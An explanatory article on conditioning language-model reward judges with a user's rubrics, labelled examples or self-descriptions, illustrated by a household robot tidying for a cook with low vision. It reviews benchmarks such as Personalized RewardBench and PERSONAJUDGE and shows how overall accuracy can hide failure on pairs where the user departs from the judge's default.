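# Conditioning language-model judges on a user's rubrics, examples and personas

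## How a language-model judge turns a user's goal into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the training set-up returns a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, so that actions with a high reward become more probable. The algorithm is designed to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run from start to finish. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the agent is for.

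*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat's builder can write this goal as a single line of code that gives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes it learns to heat when the room is cold and stop when it is warm, because that policy collects more reward.

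Suppose a household robot clears up after meals for a person with low vision who cooks every day. She wants the kettle, salt, oil and knife block left on the counter in that order from left to right, because she finds them by reaching. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Contextual Inquiry of People with Vision Impairments in Cooking*, observed 12 legally or totally blind people cooking in their own kitchens. All 12 agreed that knowing exactly where things are was very important, and four had trouble finding items because family or friends had put them in the wrong place. A robot that tidies in the ordinary way could cause the same trouble after every meal.

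A reward formula for "the kitchen as this cook needs it" would have to cover every item, exception and new purchase. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can replace the formula. Someone describes the goal in words, and the model compares the description with what the robot did. A language model that scores or compares outcomes in this way is called a judge.

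### From episode to number

The basic procedure, which Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reward Design with Language Models*, runs as a loop. The robot completes an episode, and a small piece of software writes the episode out as text: kettle moved from counter to upper cupboard, salt moved to drawer, counter wiped. The software then assembles a prompt from a description of the task, the user's statement of her goal, the text of the episode, and a question asking whether the behaviour meets the goal. The judge answers in words. Another piece of software parses the answer into a number, say 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The learning algorithm takes that number as the reward and updates the policy, and the robot starts the next episode. In symbols:

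reward = g( LLM( task + goal + f(episode) + question ) )

Here f turns the episode into text, LLM is the judge, g turns its answer into a number, and the plus signs join pieces of text end to end.

The user's only input is a statement of the goal, which she writes once, before training begins. The judge can then apply it to thousands of episodes. Where the statement leaves something open, the judge relies on what it learned in its own training.

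Newer systems keep the loop and change its parts. *RLAnything* (2026), a training system whose tests include agents that operate a computer screen, gives the judge the agent's objective, a log of its earlier actions, an image of the screen and the latest step, and collects a judgment on each step. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the reward arrives only at the end of the episode, as a weighted sum:

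R = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

A separate judge call scores each criterion Rᵢ, and λᵢ is that criterion's weight. Poorly chosen weights can produce the wrong ranking even when every verdict is correct. Suppose clean surfaces have a weight of 0.8 and the order of the items 0.2. A robot that wipes everything down but hides the kettle earns 0.8, while one that keeps the order but misses a stain earns 0.2, even though the cook would send back the first robot. The judges in that work also receive privileged information about the correct way to do the task. For a personal goal, the user is the main source of such information.

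### The default, and goals that run against it

Suppose the prompt gives only the goal "tidy the kitchen". The judge will probably give a high score to a clear counter and a low score to one with a row of objects along it. A judge's default is the verdict it gives when it has no information about the user.

Some researchers deliberately rely on such defaults. *Housekeep* (2022), a benchmark of untidy virtual houses, is based on the view that an agent should be able to tidy a home without an explicit goal, and it explores whether language models know where people usually like things to go. A robot needs that knowledge in many households. *TidyBot* (2023), which built a robot that sorts household objects, instead started from the observation that people differ so widely in where they keep things that a "one size fits all" plan works poorly.

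Part of a judge's default comes from the preferences of the many people who labeled its training data, and part predates those labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models (judges that developers train on preference data) inherit value biases from the language models they are built on.

A goal is atypical if the user often prefers the outcome that the default ranks lower. Whether a goal is atypical therefore depends on the judge as well as the user. The cook's wish is sensible, and a judge trained mostly on data from people with low vision might rank outcomes as she does. An atypical goal conflicts with the default only in some cases. The cook, like anyone else, wants the spilled milk gone and the fridge door shut. She disagrees with the judge only about where things belong, so even a judge that ignores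 her goal will match her preferences about much of what the robot does.

### Prompted judges and trained reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that gets its instructions as text. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for comparing the answers of two chat assistants. The judge's instructions are to act as an "impartial judge", to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour an answer for its length, its position or the name of the assistant. These instructions are sensible for ranking chatbots for the general public, but they don't help the cook because they include none of her own criteria.

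Developers build a reward model by further training a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of two outcomes and a label marking the one a person preferred. They usually add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into a single number, which is the score.

Conditioning a judge means giving it information about one user so that its scores change. A prompted judge can only receive this information as text in its prompt, while a reward model can also store it in its parameters through further training on that user's labels. According to Lambert, prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on standard reward-model tests. Those tests mostly measure correctness or agreement with other benchmarks, so the gap is weak evidence of which type follows an unusual user better.

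### Scores, choices and the Bradley-Terry formula

A judge can rate one outcome on its own, such as from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two outcomes. Only the rating can serve directly as a reward, because the learning algorithm needs a number for each episode. People who label data can also rate or compare, and Lambert reports that common practice is to train on comparisons. A comparison records only which of two outcomes is better, so it still carries information when both are poor.

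The Bradley-Terry model connects comparisons with scores. It assumes that each outcome has a hidden score r and that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Let A be the kitchen with everything in the cupboards and B the kitchen with the four items in order on the counter. Suppose a reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that a person will choose A over B with probability sigmoid(1.2), or about 0.77. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

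If information about the cook lowers the difference from 1.2 to 0.2, the predicted probability of A drops from 77 to 55 per cent, but the judge still picks the wrong kitchen. Conditioning has to lower the difference by more than 1.2 points to reverse the verdict, and by 2.4 to make the judge as confident in the cook's favour as it was against her.

Training a reward model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a penalty on each labelled pair:

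penalty = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

With the scores above, the penalty is 0.26 if the labeller chose the cupboards and 1.46 if the labeller chose the counter. Labels that contradict the model therefore change its parameters more than labels that confirm it, which helps a user who supplies her own labels. Pooling labels from many people works against a user whose goal differs from the majority's. If nine labellers in ten choose the cupboards, and the model cannot tell the labellers apart, the best-fitting score difference is log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the cupboards. The tenth labeller may have a different goal and a good reason for it, but the formula treats her choice only as a 10 per cent chance that the majority's preference fails to show.

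### What the agent does with the scores

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-N sampling, in which the agent produces N candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The robot might draft eight plans for clearing up and carry out the one with the highest score. Its policy does not change, so it drafts the same kind of plans the next evening.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected and less probable when they turn out worse, while limiting how far a single update can move the policy. It does this by clipping the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it has passed a set margin in the intended direction. With a margin of 0.2, if an action with a probability of 10 per cent turns out better than expected,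 there is no incentive to raise its probability beyond 12 per cent.

Under PPO, the judge's default can also train the robot away from the arrangement the cook wants. Suppose that six of eight practice episodes end with everything in the cupboards and two end with the items in order on the counter, as the cook prefers. A judge given only "tidy the kitchen" gives the six a reward of 1 and the two a reward of 0. Relative to the average of 0.75, the cupboard episodes score +0.25 and the counter episodes −0.75, so the update makes the counter arrangement rarer. After enough rounds the robot may stop trying it at all, and a better reward would then have no examples of it to reinforce.

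### What the cook can supply

She can tell the judge what she wants in several ways. She could label a few examples, marking this evening's kitchen as right and yesterday's as wrong. She could write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "no marks if the kettle is in a cupboard" and "full marks only if salt stands between kettle and oil". Or she could describe herself as a daily cook with low vision and leave the judge to infer how she wants the counter arranged. The judge might wrongly infer that she wants it clear, since a clear counter can seem safer for someone who sees poorly.

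A model could also infer what she cares about from a record of her past choices, such as taking the kettle back out of the cupboard. *EgoAsk* (2026), which concerns teaching household robots about one person's belongings, describes earlier methods that infer placement rules from a few examples the user provides, and others that learn from how the user arranged things before. Finally, she could compare many outcomes two at a time and let someone train a reward model on her answers alone.

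A self-description, a rubric or a set of labels is more useful to her the more it changes the judge's verdicts where she and the default judge disagree, and the less effort or disclosure it requires. Agreement about spilled milk doesn't count, because the default judge already agreed with her about that. A self-description takes a minute but discloses something personal. A rubric takes more thought, because she has to anticipate the situations it will apply to, including the day she buys a second bottle of oil. Labeling takes longer the more examples there are, and for someone with low vision, checking photographs of a kitchen may be the most laborious way to explain where the kettle goes.

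## Measuring whether a judge follows the user or its defaults

Tests of a conditioned judge usually report a single accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the outcome the user prefers. Suppose the cook with low vision labels 100 pairs of tidied kitchens. In 75 pairs, she prefers the kitchen that the default judge also picks, because the other one has milk on the floor or an open fridge. In the other 25, the default-opposed pairs, she prefers the kitchen that the default judge ranks lower, usually because the kettle and knife block are out on the counter. The default judge therefore scores 75 per cent with no information about her.

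Her family adds a description of her to the prompt, and the score rises to 80 per cent. Even with this higher score, the judge may be right on 72 of the 75 agreed pairs but only 8 of the 25 default-opposed ones. It would then still choose the wrong kitchen about two times in three when asked where the kettle goes, which is worse than tossing a coin. Another judge could also score 80 per cent with a very different split between the two groups.

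| Judge | Right on 75 agreed pairs | Right on 25 default-opposed pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the cook | 75 | 0 | 75% |
| Conditioned, mostly keeps its default | 72 | 8 | 80% |
| Conditioned, mostly follows the cook | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| Default verdicts, 32% flipped at random | 51 | 8 | 59% |

The bottom row is needed because a high score on default-opposed pairs isn't enough either. Random flipping gets the same 8 pairs right without using any information about the cook, and it ruins the verdicts on spilled milk. Even the judge that mostly follows her makes 15 mistakes on pairs where she and the default agree, and a robot trained on its verdicts could learn bad habits from those mistakes.

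If q is the share of default-opposed pairs, the average combines two accuracies:

accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on agreed pairs + q × accuracy on default-opposed pairs

Accuracy on the agreed pairs can't exceed 1, so the average also gives a minimum for the default-opposed pairs:

accuracy on default-opposed pairs ≥ 1 − (1 − accuracy) / q

If q = 0.25, an average of 0.80 gives a minimum of 0.20, or 5 pairs out of 25, and an average of 0.99 gives a minimum of 0.96. A near-perfect average is therefore enough to show that the judge follows the user rather than its defaults, but a middling one is little evidence either way.

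To compute the split, the tester only has to run the same judge on the same pairs without the user's information and mark the pairs where its verdict differs from the user's label. Collecting the labels takes more work. The cook had to label 100 pairs to produce 25 default-opposed ones, and a result of 8 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 52 per cent. The tester also has to redo the split for each new judge, since another model may have a different default.

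### Distance to the user's choices

A judge can shift towards a user without changing its verdict, as the Bradley-Terry example showed when a score difference fell from 1.2 to 0.2. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, give a test that registers such shifts. They propose it for steerable pluralism, the property of a model that people can set to reflect any of several values or perspectives on request. The test compares the model's answers with those of real people who hold the perspective:

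Δ = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

H is how often the people in question give each answer, and P₀ and P₁ are how often the model gives each answer without and with conditioning. D measures the distance between two such distributions. A positive Δ means that conditioning brought the model's answers closer to the people's.

One possible D is total variation distance, which for a question with two answers is the absolute difference between the user's and the judge's probabilities of choosing a given answer. Suppose the cook prefers the counter arrangement to the cupboards on 90 per cent of evenings, and the unconditioned judge prefers it 25 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.65. If a rubric then raises the judge's figure to 60 per cent, the distance falls to 0.30 and Δ is +0.35.

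Suppose the family had written only that she has low vision, and the judge inferred that she wants a clear counter. Its preference for the counter arrangement drops to 5 per cent. The description has moved the judge by 20 points, but in the wrong direction, so the distance has grown to 0.85 and Δ is −0.20. A judge can also move in the right direction and go too far. If another user prefers the counter 60 per cent of the time and conditioning takes the judge from 40 to 95 per cent, the judge ends up further from his preference than it began. A study that reported only how much the verdicts changed would count all three cases as successful steering.

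For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani require evidence about the target that is independent of the label in the prompt. They also check that the improvement survives a rewording of the condition, that the model's unrelated abilities stay intact, and that its answers stay the same on questions where people barely differ, since the condition gives no reason to change them.

Averaging can also make this test misleading. The survey gives a hypothetical question on which members of two equally large groups choose answer A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the overall rate of 0.5, but it is off by 0.6 within each group. In the cook's 100 pairs, with the share of wrong verdicts as the distance, the first conditioned judge has an overall Δ of +0.05. This combines a Δ of −0.04 on the agreed pairs with +0.32 on the default-opposed pairs, where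 the distance is still 0.68.

The survey's test requires a distribution of human answers, which is easier to get for a group than for one person. If a single user labels each pair once, there is only one right answer per pair, and the distance test reduces to the accuracy split.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges against the criteria of individual users. It draws on LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions that people had posted, with each person's earlier posts and a list of "rubric aspects", the points that person would want an answer to cover. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. A typical question has about five aspects.

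Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each question, using prompts that contained the question and relevant earlier posts. The prompt for the preferred answer listed the aspects as points the user expected, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as points the user did not want and the model should avoid. For example, one user was bored with a PhD and asked whether to tell the supervisor. The aspects included communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The preferred answer recommends an open conversation and a proposal to change direction, while the rejected answer tells the student to rework the research itself and leaves the supervisor out.

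Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and coverage of the aspects. Answers they found faulty were rewritten, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The preferred answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for coverage in the three subject areas, and the rejected answers averaged between 1.44 and 1.49.

#### Judges without information about the user

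Ma and colleagues first had 17 judges choose between the answers with no information about the user. Some were reward models that output a score, and others were language models that state a choice. All but one scored between 60 and 76 per cent in every subject area. The exception, the smallest of three InternLM2 reward models, ranged from 48.5 to 59 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 75.94 per cent on the lifestyle questions.

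These scores are better read as a measurement of the judge's default than as evidence that current reward models struggle with personalisation, which is how the paper presents them. A judge that knows nothing about the user can follow her only by coincidence, so its accuracy is the share of pairs on which its default agrees with her. For Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions, about 24 per cent of the pairs are default-opposed. Ma and colleagues explain that the scores exceed 50 per cent because many personal criteria overlap with what people generally like, such as clear structure and practical advice. In the PhD example, talking to one's supervisor is also ordinary professional etiquette.

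They then gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's earlier posts and the true list of aspects, and its accuracy rose to 97.8 per cent on arts, 99.1 per cent on lifestyle and 98.6 per cent on society. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the pairs that the model's default had got wrong, but it would be at least 92 per cent in arts, 96 per cent in lifestyle and 94 per cent in society even if every remaining error fell on those pairs.

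Written criteria can therefore overturn a default almost completely when they fit the case exactly. They fit unusually well in this benchmark because the same model wrote one answer to cover the aspects and the other to avoid them, then had to recognise which was which when it judged them. The cook's rubric would be applied to kitchens that nobody had arranged to satisfy or violate it.

#### Adding the user's history

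Users seldom supply criteria for each new question, so Ma and colleagues also tested how accurate a judge is with only the user's earlier posts. Putting the raw posts in the prompt made the judge less accurate than giving it no user information. They attribute the drop to training, because most reward models learn from questions and answers and are not trained to infer from old posts what a user wants now.

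The judges regained the accuracy they had lost, and in many cases exceeded their score without user information, when they received a list of likely aspects as criteria in place of the user's posts. Another model, called a planner, writes this list after reading the new question and the posts. The user does no extra work, but the planner had to learn from more than 24,000 other questions for which the true aspects were known. The results are averages over all pairs, so the gains could come from the default-opposed pairs or from firmer verdicts on pairs that the judge already mostly got right.

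Ma and colleagues also trained judges for personalisation, using four methods. SynthesizeMe writes a profile from a user's past choices, while GPO, VPL and PAL learn how preferences vary between users. For comparison, they trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The training pairs came from a different source, Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. With an 8-billion-parameter base model and no profile, the five methods scored between 49 and 68 per cent, below the best of the general-purpose judges.

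Adding a profile raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and subject. The largest gain was 7.4 points, from 49 to 57 per cent, for PAL on lifestyle questions. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, accuracy rose in only 5 of the 15 combinations, and the Bradley-Terry model lost 2.6 points on lifestyle. Conclusions about the methods are hard to draw from these results because the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to modify methods that normally learn from many choices by the same person. The Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe versions labelled "without" a profile also still received some context about the user.

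#### Whether the answers differ only in personal fit

The annotators' scores don't quite support the benchmark's central claim that both answers are equally good by general standards and differ only in how well they suit the user. On society questions, the preferred answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and 4.98 for relevance, while the rejected ones averaged 4.30 and 4.50. In the other two areas, the preferred answers scored higher on helpfulness, relevance and factual accuracy.

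Some of this is unavoidable, since an answer that leaves out what the asker wanted to know is less helpful to her. But it means that a judge can pick the preferred answer because it is better in general. Ma and colleagues also checked for cruder shortcuts by training two simple classifiers on style alone, one on the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" and the other on features such as length and punctuation. These reached between 61 and 65 per cent accuracy. Ma and colleagues consider this reassuringly low, but several of the full-scale judges scored in the same range, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs. Paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so the judges probably weren't relying on exact wording.

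The difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers matters more when the user has an atypical goal. In this benchmark, the answer the user prefers is, on average, at least as good by ordinary standards as the one she rejects. A judge can therefore do well by adding a personal criterion to its default, and it seldom has to give up a quality that counts heavily in that default. The cook's judge, by contrast, has to accept a cluttered counter despite its default preference for a tidy one.

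#### Whether the scores predict trained behaviour

Ma and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking of six reward models with the quality of the answers another model gives under their guidance. The reward models guided a half-billion-parameter language model in two ways. In best-of-N, it wrote 16 answers per question and the reward model picked one. In PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier, it trained on the reward model's scores. A larger language model then graded the final answers against the user's true aspects. This grader agreed with the human annotators about which answer was better in 97.5 per cent of the benchmark's pairs.

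Spearman's correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and the ranking by final answers was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older test sets. Agreement looks much better on other measures, which give more weight to the top of the list, mainly because the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model came first on the benchmark and in both trials.

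Six models are too few to support the paper's claim that benchmark accuracy is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. With a sample that small, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The paper points out that each model's accuracy is measured on hundreds of pairs in each subject, but this makes the six scores precise without adding more models. Most of the disagreement between the benchmark and the two trials comes from the smallest InternLM2 model, which came last on the benchmark and second in both trials. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Testing a few more models could strengthen or weaken the result.

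### Studies that separate the contested cases

Few studies report a judge's accuracy on pairs where the user's preference differs from the judge's default. Several come close by separating the cases where a person disagrees with other people.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose reply A, reply B or "neutral". A language-model judge then tried to predict one annotator's choices after seeing examples of that person's earlier judgments. Three people labelled each item, and the majority label served as the consensus. Individual annotators departed from the consensus on 20.2 per cent of the harmlessness items and 23.3 per cent of the helpfulness items. On those items, the judge matched the annotator's label 36.7 per cent of the time for harmlessness and 36.0 per cent for helpfulness. The published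 figures imply that where the annotator agreed with the consensus, the judge matched the label on about 52 per cent of harmlessness items and 58 per cent of helpfulness items.

The judge's score of 36 or 37 per cent on the contested items is weak, because a random guess among three labels would be right a third of the time, although He and colleagues correctly point out that always predicting the consensus would score zero. The judge's departures from the consensus are better evidence of individual signal. It departed 12 to 15 percentage points more often on items where the annotator also did. When it departed on one of those items, it chose the annotator's label over the third label 62 to 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

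Human consensus is also an imperfect substitute for a judge's default. Without any examples, the judges in this study disagreed with the individual annotator on about 55 per cent of the harmlessness items, whereas annotators disagreed with the consensus of the others on only 20 per cent. This is probably mainly because annotators chose the neutral option for 44 per cent of these items, while the unconditioned judges chose it for 1 or 2 per cent. So on many items the judge's default differed from what nearly everyone thought. Splitting the items by whether the user agrees with the human consensus counts these as agreement, even though the judge would need conditioning to match the user.

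The same pattern appears when classifiers label offensive posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three classifiers on HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators had labelled for hate speech and offensive language. Only one of the three learned to predict each annotator's label with a separate output. It was the most accurate on posts where annotators agreed, at 82.6 per cent, and the least accurate on disputed posts, at 54.5 per cent. Across all three classifiers, roughly 70 per cent of the predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label. The errors of the classifier with separate outputs may come partly from its last step, which averages those outputs and can erase a minority view that one of them had learned.

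More data from each person may not solve the problem. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual annotators are more accurate for people who agree more with others. It found no statistically significant benefit from having more labels from a person. This evidence is correlational, so extra labels might still help a given user.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) sets a user's stated preference against a social norm, such as a rule of hospitality. The language models followed the preference in about 24 per cent of cases, even though the prompt stated it plainly. The rate barely changed with the strength of the preference, from 24.4 per cent for low-stakes preferences to 23.5 per cent for strong ones. However, the models were deciding what someone should do, and deferring to a host or a parent may sometimes be the right decision.

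Other work identifies atypical users before any judge runs. *PAFO* (2026) computes a support rate, which is how often other users agree with a given user's preference pairs. A low rate indicates rare tastes. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) labels people as minority users if a majority vote predicts their choices less than half the time. The cook agrees with the default on 75 of 100 pairs, so she might not count as a minority user by that standard, even though all 25 of her disagreements could concern what she most needs the robot to get right.

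### Ruling out other explanations for a gain

A judge may improve on a user's pairs mainly because the examples in its prompt clarify the task or the answer format, which anyone's examples could do. Swapping in another user's information can test for this. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) scores each user's pairs with weights learned from that user, from another user picked at random, and from all users together. It measures the gain from personalisation as the result with the user's own weights minus the result with the other user's. He et al. ran a similar check, in which examples from the right annotator gave an accuracy of 47.7 per cent on harmlessness and 51.5 per cent on helpfulness, compared with 45.0 and 47.1 per cent for examples from other people.

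*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that a random swap can exaggerate the gain, because another person's history differs in subject as well as in preferences. If the tester replaced the cook's kitchen records with a neighbour's gardening notes, the judge might do worse only because it had lost information about kitchens. A sighted neighbour's kitchen records would make a fairer comparison.

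An even simpler baseline is to predict each person's most frequent label every time. In the study by He and colleagues, this rule scored 50.2 per cent on harmlessness for items with a clear consensus, compared with 49.0 per cent for their judge. On helpfulness, the judge scored 52.7 per cent and the rule 46.4 per cent, but they found no statistically significant advantage for the judge on either task. A judge could therefore gain several points over its default by learning that someone often answers "neutral", without learning anything about what that person likes.

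Test designers can also remove the default's head start. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, did this for models that write responses in a user's preferred style. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their writing, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden table links that trait to a taste in responses, such as liking or disliking persuasive ones. The sign of each link is random. For any response written without knowledge of the user, the expected score is therefore zero:

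E[score] = Σ E[link] × E[trait × strength of the style in the response] = 0, because E[link] = 0

The random signs cancel a grader's bias towards any style, however strong, so a model that ignores the user wins exactly half of its comparisons on average. If a test for judges were balanced in the same way, half its pairs would be default-opposed. A judge with 80 per cent accuracy overall would then be right on at least 60 per cent of those pairs, compared with a minimum of only 20 per cent in the cook's test.

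Random tastes have a drawback, though. The cook's arrangement makes sense given her eyesight, and a judge deserves credit for making that connection. That ability doesn't help in a test where the links are arbitrary.

Spohn and colleagues also found evidence against letting another language model decide whether personalisation has worked. They prompted a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. A language model grading for personalisation gave the result 1.78, compared with 0.81 for a generic reply. The user's own labels are a safer standard, but users don't always repeat their own choices, which limits how well a judge can score. *When Personalization Meets Reality* treats the room for improvement as the gap between what a shared model already achieves and how consistently users repeat their choices. If the cook saw the same pairs again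 a month later and repeated 90 per cent of her choices, a judge starting from 75 per cent would have about 15 points to gain, not 25. Because He and colleagues did not retest their annotators, nobody knows how far above 37 per cent a perfect judge could have scored on the contested items.

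## Showing the judge examples of preferred outcomes

A user who finds her goal hard to define may still recognise outcomes that meet it. She can give the judge few-shot examples, a handful of labelled cases in its prompt. The judge's parameters stay the same, so deleting the examples restores its default behaviour.

Kwon and colleagues introduced a training loop in which such examples can replace the written statement of the goal. In one of their tasks, an agent called Alice bargains with a partner called Bob over books, hats and balls, and the user wants Alice to bargain in a particular style. Each example contains an earlier negotiation, with one line for each proposal, refusal or agreement, followed by a question asking whether Alice showed the desired style, the answer "yes" or "no", and a short reason. The new negotiation follows in the same form, and the judge has to supply the answer.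 If it gives neither "yes" nor "no", the software skips that negotiation.

In a simpler game, Kwon and colleagues removed the task description that precedes the examples. This made little difference to accuracy, which fell by about 4 points with ten unexplained examples and rose by 8 with a single explained one.

### Ultimatums and negotiations

These 2023 experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 far weaker than current models. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs still show what examples can and can't do.

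In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Kwon and colleagues trained agents to play the second player for several imaginary users. One user rejected any share below 30 per cent, and another rejected any share below 60 per cent. The second user's goal is more unusual because she rejects even an equal split. Both users' prompts contained the same ten proposals, so the judge could distinguish the users only by the labels on those proposals.

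A small neural network trained only on ten labelled splits, without explanations, did about as well as GPT-3 given the same ten. The rule is a single threshold, and ten cases are enough to locate it roughly. When there was only one example with a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the network, which couldn't process text, got worse. Removing the explanation reduced GPT-3's labelling accuracy (the share of its rewards that matched the user's true rule) by about 32 points and the accuracy of the trained agents by 29.

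A single label leaves too many possibilities open. A user who rejects an offer of 20 per cent of the money could require at least 30 per cent, at least 60 per cent, or at least $100. A brief reason from the user can narrow down these possibilities.

In the negotiation task, Alice bargained with Bob in one of four styles: versatile (she never repeats a proposal), stubborn (she keeps repeating hers), competitive (she ends up with more points than Bob) or push-over (she ends up with fewer). For each style, the judge saw three examples with explanations but no definition. Its labelling accuracy averaged 0.90. A network trained on the same three examples averaged 0.50 and needed hundreds more labels to match the judge. Agents trained on the judge's rewards showed the right style 80 per cent of the time, close to the 84 per cent for agents trained on the true rule.

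The versatile style shows how an average can mislead. The small network was about as accurate as GPT-3 on this style, but only because it answered "no" 96 per cent of the time and about 70 per cent of the negotiations weren't versatile. An agent that almost never gets a reward has almost nothing to learn from, and the one trained on the network's labels did much worse.

Kwon and colleagues also varied the prompt for the stubborn style, where the original accuracy was 0.97. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", lowered accuracy to 0.91. Using new example negotiations lowered it to 0.93, even though some sets had only "yes" labels or only "no" labels. Rewriting the explanations or leaving them out lowered it most, to 0.79.

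These results don't separate the effect of the examples from the judge's default. The question in the prompt named the style, and GPT-3 could presumably interpret "stubborn" and "competitive" fairly well without examples. Kwon and colleagues didn't test a judge that had the name but no examples, so the name alone may account for some of the 0.90. A harder test would involve a user who means something unusual by "stubborn".

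### Scrambled payoffs and flipped labels

Two other results from the same work come closer to testing the default. In the first, which used no examples, the prompt gave GPT-3 the payoff table of a well-known two-player game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked it to pick the outcomes that met a stated objective, such as the greatest total reward or equal rewards. Stating the objective raised labelling accuracy by 48 points on average over a prompt that asked only what the players should choose. When Kwon and colleagues scrambled the tables, so that familiar actions led to unfamiliar payoffs, the gain shrank to 36 points. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included the standard versions.

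If so, the model's training interfered with its use of the facts in the prompt. But those were facts about a game, whereas a user with an atypical goal has to overcome a preference in the model. GPT-3 showed little sign of a preference here. When given no objective, it scored close to chance, often inventing payoffs and reasoning incoherently.

The second result comes from a pilot study with ten people. Each chose a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", either from the list or of their own. They then labelled three sample negotiations "yes" or "no" and gave a reason for each label. Kwon and colleagues trained one agent with these examples and another with the same examples but the opposite labels. The participants rated how well each agent fitted their chosen style on a scale from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56.

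The judge was clearly using the labels. Its default can't have agreed with both a set of labels and its opposite, so one agent in each pair probably learned from examples that contradicted the default. But that may always have been the second agent, whose examples had flipped labels. A third agent, trained by a judge given only the name of the style, would have shown whether the users' own examples made a difference. If that agent had also scored about 3.7, the users' examples would have added nothing, and only the flipped ones would have changed the judge's decisions.

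### Choosing examples through a dialogue

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that selects the examples and interviews the user about them. In the first study, an agent moves around a grid of four orchards, one of which it owns, and can pick apples or collect garbage. The user decides what counts as respectful behaviour towards the neighbours.

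The system sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes into groups of similar behaviour and shows the user a typical episode from each group. She explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful. GPT-4 Turbo then guesses which features her answers depend on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other features she might consider, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. She can accept or correct these guesses and suggestions.

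All of this goes into the judge's prompt. The judge then scores a new set of episodes, and the system asks the user about the one where the judge is least confident:

confidence = | P(respectful) − P(not respectful) |

The study's 21 participants spent about 16 minutes on the dialogue and then each labelled 50 episodes. Blair and colleagues tested the judge on 20 of these. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful episodes, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. The judge scored 68 per cent with the full dialogue and 59 per cent with a prompt in the style of Kwon and colleagues, which contained only the user's first explanations. A small network trained on 30 of the user's own labels also scored 59 per cent, while a network trained on all 630 labels from the group scored 48 per cent. The participants evidently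 meant different things by respect. They mentioned 12 features between them, and only one pair relied on the same set.

The second study gave nine people dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53 to 65 per cent, but a small network trained on 30 of the person's own labels reached 79 per cent, and a network trained on everyone's labels reached 77. A caption in the paper says that the dialogue system consistently outperforms the alternatives, which these numbers contradict. People agreed with one another more in this study, so a model of the group predicted their labels better than a judge conditioned on the individual.

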